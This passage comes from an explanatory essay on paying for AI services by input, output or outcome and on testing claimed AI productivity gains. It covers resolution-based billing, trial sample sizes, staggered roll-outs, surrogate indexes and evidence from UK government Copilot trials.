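Pay by output has worked well in some jobs. When a company that installs car windscreens changed from salaries to a rate per windscreen, production rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the job attracted people who were good at it. Gibbons calls the case an exception, because few jobs are as narrow or as easy to check. A fitted windscreen is also close to what the customer wants, so the output and the outcome hardly differ.

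Rewarding A while hoping for B may even be sensible. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr that organisations often have to pursue two conflicting goals at once. If the accounting company's programmers already care about reliability out of professional pride, a modest reward for features might balance the two goals. But the reward could slowly weaken the pride the company is relying on.

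Scott Wu, the chief executive of Cognition, told an interviewer that companies should stop ranking engineers by tokens and rank them "by how much output they're actually producing". That would be better, because faking a working feature is harder than wasting tokens. But like the feature bonus, it would still leave out reliability.

### Paying for AI by result

Companies that buy AI services can also choose between paying for outputs and paying for outcomes. When Intercom began selling its AI customer support agent, Fin, in 2023, it charged $0.99 for each case Fin resolved. When Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024, it charged $2 per conversation, whether or not the conversation helped. Other vendors charge a monthly fee per user or a price per token.

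| Basis of the charge | Place on the chain | Who loses most if the AI fails | Easiest way to inflate the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | Input | Buyer | Sell seats that nobody uses |
| Token | Input | Buyer | Take more steps than the job needs |
| Conversation | Output | Buyer | Count very short or repeated chats |
| Resolved case | Outcome for the customer, if the definition is good | Vendor | Count unsolved cases as solved |

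Paying by token and paying by result carry different risks. Suppose the accounting company receives 1,000 support questions a month, and an AI agent uses $0.20 of tokens on each. Paying by token costs $200 however many the agent solves. At $1 per resolved case, the company pays $600 if the agent solves 600 and $150 if it solves 150. The two prices are equal when the agent solves 20% of the questions. If the company expects a much higher rate, the extra cost of paying by result is a kind of insurance premium, and a company that has already tested the agent may not need the insurance.

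Paying by result also gives the vendor a reason to economise. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) describes companies looking for tools that send easy requests to cheaper models, after finding that staff used expensive ones even to write emails. A buyer who pays per token has to find these savings, while a vendor paid a fixed fee per case looks for them because it keeps the difference. The vendor may then choose a model so cheap that the answers get worse, so the buyer will want to watch for this.

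Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as resolved. Intercom's definition counted a case if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left the conversation without asking for more help. The second rule is convenient because most people don't bother to confirm that an answer worked, but it also counts customers who gave up. The records of human support teams have the same problem. The vendor runs the agent, keeps the record and sends the bill, so a buyer who relies on the vendor's count has no independent check.

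The overpaid fee is a small part of what a wrong count costs. Suppose the agent bills for 600 resolved cases a month, but 100 of those customers actually gave up. The accounting company has overpaid by $100. If five of the 100 cancel a $500-a-year subscription, it also loses $2,500 a year in revenue, with no sign of a problem on the bill.

A resolution rate can also overstate how much work an agent saves if the agent solves mostly easy cases. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 questions are about passwords and similar matters and take a person 5 minutes each, while the other 400 take 30 minutes each. If the agent solves only the 600 easy ones, the vendor can truthfully report a resolution rate of 60%, but the support staff's work falls by only 20%, from 250 hours to 200. At $30 an hour, the company saves $1,500 for a fee of $600, which is a good bargain but a much smaller saving than a manager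 might infer from the 60%. The remaining staff will also look worse on any measure of cases solved per hour, because they now handle only the hard cases.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests another limit, because it predicts that a company will keep work in-house when the work builds something valuable but hard to measure. In studies of electronics firms, as the model predicts, firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople instead of outside representatives when they found each person's sales hard to measure. Customers' goodwill is also valuable and hard to measure. It belongs to the accounting company, and a vendor paid per case has little reason to spend extra time on it.

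Buyers can write better terms. They can refuse to pay for a case if the same customer returns with the same problem within a week, set separate prices for easy and hard questions, and ask a random sample of customers whether the answer worked. These terms cost money to enforce, so they make more sense for a company with a million cases a year than for one with a thousand.

For other AI work, a fee per result is harder to define. One large American airline in SemiAnalysis's interviews ties AI budgets to expected revenue. For a project that should bring in $10 million, the finance team approves $1 million of total spending, and the project's managers decide how much of that to spend on tokens. This makes people think about what the tokens are for. But the forecast comes from people who want the project to go ahead, so the airline also has to compare it with the actual revenue later.

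### When each basis works better

Payment by outcome works best when there are many similar cases, the result is clear within days, and someone other than the seller can check it. Routine support questions nearly meet these conditions. Moving a program to another language would too, if the buyer already has a thorough set of tests.

Paying by output suits work where each item is nearly equivalent to the outcome and an inspector can easily reject bad ones, as with windscreens. The accounting company could pay a contractor, human or AI, a fixed price for each of 200 old reports converted to a new format, because it knows it needs all 200. It shouldn't pay by the report when the contractor decides how many reports to write.

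Paying for inputs, such as tokens or hours, makes sense when nobody can yet say what a good result would be. A company exploring whether AI can help its designers will learn more from a fixed budget than from a contract with a made-up target. The buyer then bears the whole risk of failure, so it needs a spending cap and a date for deciding whether to continue.

Most programmers and office workers do a mixture of measurable and unmeasurable tasks, and a salary with a manager's judgement is usually better for them than any formula. Pay based on judgement can still reward results. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer known for paying by the piece, bases about half of its workers' pay on a supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Managers can be unfair or mistaken, but they can notice that someone prevented a crash, or that a colleague split one change into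 30 pull requests.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend grouping tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure. The accounting company could give its 600 easy questions to an AI service that charges per resolved case, and keep the 400 hard ones for salaried staff whom it doesn't rank by speed. The company would need to check occasionally that the service passes hard questions on promptly instead of frustrating the customer.

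## How can a claimed productivity gain be tested?

To test a claimed gain, an analyst needs to know what the company counted, what it compared that count with, which tasks and months the figure covers, what the extra work cost, and what changed for users. Companies usually have good records of what their staff produce but poor records of how it affects customers. Outcomes also vary so much between teams that even a well-run trial can miss a small gain.

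Suppose a software company announces that "AI made our 200 engineers 40% more productive", and its evidence is that they merged 40% more pull requests this spring than last spring. This evidence supports a much narrower claim, because a pull request is an output. The company also has to show that its pull requests still contain as much work as they did a year ago.

### What the company compared

The 40% compares one year with another, and plenty besides AI may have changed in between. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The researchers followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month.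 The researchers estimated the rise in several ways from the same records.

| Comparison | Rise in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025 | 109% |
| Each developer's months with AI against their own months without it, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month | 22% |
| The same, but letting the gain grow as a developer uses AI more, at April 2026 levels of use | 46% |
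| Developers who had started using AI against only those who had not yet started | 14% or 18%, depending on the method (either could be zero) |

The researchers prefer the 46%. They think the lowest figures are too low because those methods attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to general changes over time. AI may have caused some of that rise, for instance through the automated reviewers that checked everybody's code. A plain before-and-after figure like the 40% includes the whole rise, along with any effect of new managers, new projects and pressure from management.

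Because the company had made the count a target, the researchers also looked for padding, and they found little. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the extra pull requests were more often features and bug fixes than routine upkeep. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers point out that none of these checks measures how much the added code accomplishes. AI's wordiness may also explain some of the added length.

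### Which tasks, and over what period

An average gain of 40% can hide large differences. At the company with the target, adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero. If most of the 200 engineers maintain old code, a gain measured on a new product won't apply to them. The average adopter's gain was 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine, so the result also depends on when a company stops measuring.

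The analyst must also ask whether staff would have done the tasks without AI, since counting time saved on new tasks overstates the rise in value. Few organisations have checked this. Britain's Department for Business and Trade did so in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave 1,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot for three months, and about 300 of them kept a diary for a week. For each task, they estimated how long it took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. They also recorded whether they had used the result and whether they had done the task only because they had Copilot. The table shows the average hours saved per task.

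| Task | Staff's own estimate | After adjusting for results they didn't use | After also adjusting for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The last column counts the time spent on each extra task entirely as a loss, which understates the saving because some of the extra work was presumably useful. The middle column credits the same tasks with all the hours they would have taken by hand, which overstates it. If the staff's estimates are right, the true saving lies between the two.

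### Cost per change and cost per result

The extra pull requests also cost money. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 a month per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, even though the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68% and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The cost of reviewers' time is harder to see than the cost of tokens because it is included in their salaries instead of billed separately.

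Suppose each of the 200 engineers costs $45,000 a quarter, and together they use about $0.5 million of tokens a quarter at the April 2026 rate. The company spends $0.4 million more on outside testers to cope with the extra changes. It measures the outcome by counting the problems that customers reported and later confirmed were gone.

| Per quarter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | $9.0 million | $9.0 million |
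| Tokens | none | $0.5 million |
| Extra testers | none | $0.4 million |
| Total cost | $9.0 million | $9.9 million |
| Accepted changes | 6,000 | 8,400 |
| Customer problems solved | 300 | 315 |
| Cost per accepted change | $1,500 | $1,179 |
| Cost per problem solved | $30,000 | $31,429 |

AI has cut the cost of a change by 21% but raised the cost of solving a problem by 5%. A manager who sees only the cost per change will want to buy more tokens. To keep the cost per problem from rising, the company would have to solve 330 problems, 10% more than before AI.

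The higher cost per problem doesn't prove that AI was a bad purchase. The company spent an extra $900,000 and solved 15 more problems, so each extra one cost $60,000. If solving a problem keeps $80,000 worth of subscriptions, the money was well spent. The engineers' salaries already cover the time they spend reviewing, so if reviewing crowds out other work, the company solves fewer problems and the cost per problem goes up. The cost per change doesn't reflect that lost work.

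The bigger difficulty is that the 15 extra problems may be luck, because a count of about 300 typically varies by about 17 from quarter to quarter even if nothing about the work changes.

### How many teams a test needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule of thumb for the size of a trial with two groups:

n = 16 × (CV / p)²

Here n is the number of people, tasks or teams in each group. CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation (how far individual results typically lie from the average) divided by the average. p is the effect the trial should detect, also as a share of the average.

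The 16 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a difference as more than chance only if it is at least about two standard errors, and they want an 80% chance of seeing one that large if the effect is real. Meeting both requires a true difference of about 2.84 standard errors. Both groups' averages are uncertain, so the squared standard error of the difference is 2 × CV² / n. Setting p equal to 2.84 standard errors gives n = 2 × 2.84² × (CV / p)², or about 16 × (CV / p)². For a 90% chance, the 16 becomes 21.

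Suppose AI cuts the time per task by 20%, and the standard deviation of task times equals their average, so CV is 1. The trial needs 16 × (1 / 0.2)² = 400 tasks in each group, which one company can manage. If AI instead raises a team's revenue by 2%, and team revenues have a CV of 0.5, the trial needs 16 × (0.5 / 0.02)² = 10,000 teams in each group. Revenue varies less than task times in this example, but the effect is a tenth as large, which alone multiplies the required number by 100.

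The company with 200 engineers has perhaps 20 teams. With ten teams in each group, the smallest effect on revenue it could expect to detect is 4 × 0.5 / √10, or about 63%.

Counting solved problems works better, because there are more of them. If half of the engineers use AI and half don't, each half solves about 150 problems a quarter. If the counts vary only by chance, their CV is about 8%. By Lehr's rule, detecting a 10% gain, which is just enough to keep AI from raising the cost per problem, would take nearly eleven quarters. Detecting a 40% gain would take about two months. In practice both tests would take longer, since some problems are harder than others and some teams are better. The company can still find out within a quarter or two whether engineers using AI solve close to 40% more customer problems, but it might need three years to learn whether AI lowers the cost of solving them.

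Online retailers can test for effects on sales because they have so many customers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments that one retail platform ran on seven uses of generative AI, with between 30,000 and 13 million subjects in each. Six experiments randomised customers, and the seventh, on advertising titles, randomised products.

### Designs that help

A company can randomly assign whole teams, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. All of a team's work then counts, whichever group the team is in. This avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second experiment, in which developers held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. Randomising teams also captures the delays that AI code causes in review. When tasks are randomised individually, those done with and without AI wait in the same review queue, so extra AI code slows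 both and the delay doesn't show up in the comparison.

Teams that sit close together still influence one another. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that a Microsoft engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were 216% higher when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used it than when none had. A control group in the same department may therefore soon start using AI too, so randomising whole departments or product lines is safer.

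These designs leave fewer units to compare, but a company can recover some precision by comparing each team with its own past results. If last year's revenue has a correlation of 0.9 with this year's, adjusting for it removes 81% of the variance (0.9² = 0.81). The test for a 2% effect then needs about 1,900 teams per group instead of 10,000, which is still more than almost any company has.

A company that wants everyone to have AI eventually can use a staggered roll-out, in which teams get the tool at different times. Randomizing the order makes early teams comparable with late ones. At the company with the target, developers chose when to start, and those who started early had already been merging far more pull requests than their colleagues.

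The analysis can still go wrong if the gain grows over time. Suppose Team A starts in January and gains 5 percentage points every month, and Team B starts in July. In July both teams improve by 5 points, so comparing B with A makes AI appear to have no effect. Comparing B only with teams that haven't started yet avoids this problem. Once every team has the tool, no such teams remain, so it helps to have a few teams start later than the rest.

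How much longer a test should run depends on how often early results mislead. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 specialists, mostly from online platforms, agreed at a workshop that effects seldom change direction over time, though their size often shifts. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, managers deciding whether to launch a change would have made the same choice after two weeks as after two months. The exceptions tend to involve quality. When Facebook dropped some of the rules that kept clickbait out of a group of users' feeds, those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

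AI-written code could follow the second pattern, since features arrive at once and maintenance problems come later. However, these findings are about changes to websites, and nobody has a comparable set of long trials of AI tools at work.

Measuring several stages of the chain for the same teams also helps. If teams with AI merge 40% more pull requests but ship only 15% more releases and solve 5% more problems, most of the gain disappears before release, and the company can look for the bottleneck there.

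### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A company that can't wait a year for renewals can try to predict them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one forecast of a late outcome. They use an experiment that records the early measures but is too recent to include the outcome, and older data that include both but not the new treatment. From the older data, they predict the outcome for each person in the experiment, given that person's early results. This prediction is the surrogate index, and the treatment's effect on it is the estimate of the treatment's effect on the outcome.

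Suppose the software company randomly assigns AI agents to half of its product lines. In its old records, a product's renewal rate tends to be 0.2 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point in the share of customers who use it weekly, and 0.5 points lower for each extra monthly support call per 100 customers. After six weeks, the products built with agents have a weekly-use share 5 points higher than the other products, and one more monthly support call per 100 customers. The predicted effect on the renewal rate is 5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = +0.5 points.

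The forecast is right only under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing that affects renewals also decided which products got agents. The lottery takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: agents affect renewals only through weekly use and support calls. This is Prentice's condition that a surrogate must capture the whole effect.
- Comparability: a given level of use and calls leads to the same renewal rate in the experiment as it did in the old records.

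Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in four Californian counties with nine years of results. They set aside the later results for one county, Riverside, and used the other three to link early employment and earnings to later ones. The estimate from the first six quarters of data was close to the programme's true long-term effect on employment, and its standard errors were 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

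The four counties ran similar programmes, but a new AI tool has no similar precedent. The old renewal records describe features that somebody thought were worth weeks of work. If agents now build features in an afternoon, customers may open them out of curiosity, and a weekly user may no longer be as likely to renew, which would break comparability. Agents may also leave code that is harder to change, so that next year's fixes arrive late and customers leave even though this year's use looked healthy, which would break surrogacy. Nobody can check surrogacy with only these two sets of data, because no product has records of both the treatment and the outcome.

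The specialists in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that these indexes work only for the kinds of changes found in the old data, and that they go out of date. They also warned about treatments that keep changing, as an AI tool does with each new model. A team can deliberately break the link between a measure and the outcome it once predicted. If weekly use once predicted renewals, a reminder sent every seven days will raise weekly use without improving the product.

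Averaging across different customers can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that greatly increases use among customers who were never going to cancel but slightly reduces it among those who were close to cancelling, so total use rises while renewals fall.

An imperfect forecast can still be useful. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which also used Netflix's 200 tests, found that running more, shorter tests was probably worth the loss of reliability. For an AI tool, it makes sense to use the index for early decisions but keep at least one trial running until the renewals are known, since even one long trial can show whether the forecasts are accurate.

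### What organisations have found

The UK government has run several large trials of AI assistants, but most of them measured staff time, which is an input. In one, 20,000 civil servants in 12 departments used Microsoft 365 Copilot and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The headline of the government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* gives the saving as a yearly total, but minutes saved on scattered emails don't necessarily add up to two free weeks.

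That trial had no comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions included one in its own evaluation, DWP (2026), which surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without. After adjusting for their jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. The comparison is still weak because the staff had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, nobody had measured their work beforehand, and all the answers were self-reported.

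The Department for Business and Trade also watched eleven people work, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in 13 minutes instead of 42, and their summaries scored higher for accuracy and quality. But they took about four and a half minutes longer to analyse data in Excel and did it less accurately, although staff had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. They made slides faster, but their slides averaged 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without Copilot. Eleven people are too few to support firm conclusions. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, but it had collected little data on productivity, so there may have been a gain.

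Organisations may make very large purchases based on the time that staff say they save. England's health service is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial with 30,000 people in which staff reported saving 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). Hospitals already record how long patients wait and how many they treat. If the health service randomly chose the order in which hospitals got the assistant, it could use these records to test whether the time saved leads to shorter waits or more patients treated.

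Companies have come closer to measuring outcomes. *Generative AI in Action* reports a trial at Alibaba that randomly assigned 5,940 recently hired support agents to work with or without an AI assistant. The company's usual system assigned customers to both groups, so neither got easier cases. Customers rated about 15% of the 2.56 million chats, which gives a direct but partial measure of what they thought. The trial lasted four weeks, and Alibaba gave every agent the assistant the day after it ended, leaving no control group for a longer study.

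In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product challenges, alone or with a colleague, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as teams without it. The company will know whether the ideas were good only if it turns them into products and people buy them.

*Mapping AI into Production* traced gains furthest, from AI use to revenue, in an experiment with 515 start-ups. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every start-up received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training. The treated group also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the others, these firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They did not hire more people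 than the others, and they sought 39.5% less outside investment.

The revenue figure is probably the least precise. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and start-up revenues vary widely. If the standard deviation of revenue is three times the mean and the firms were split evenly between groups, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 75% or more. When only large estimates can reach statistical significance, those that do tend to be too high.

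Both groups had the same tools, so the experiment measures the value of knowing where to use AI, not the value of AI itself. The gain in revenue was larger than the gain in tasks completed, whereas on GitHub the gain in releases was smaller than the gain in code. One reason may be that the information changed what the start-ups worked on, mostly in product development and strategy, and a firm that picks a better product can earn far more without doing much more work.
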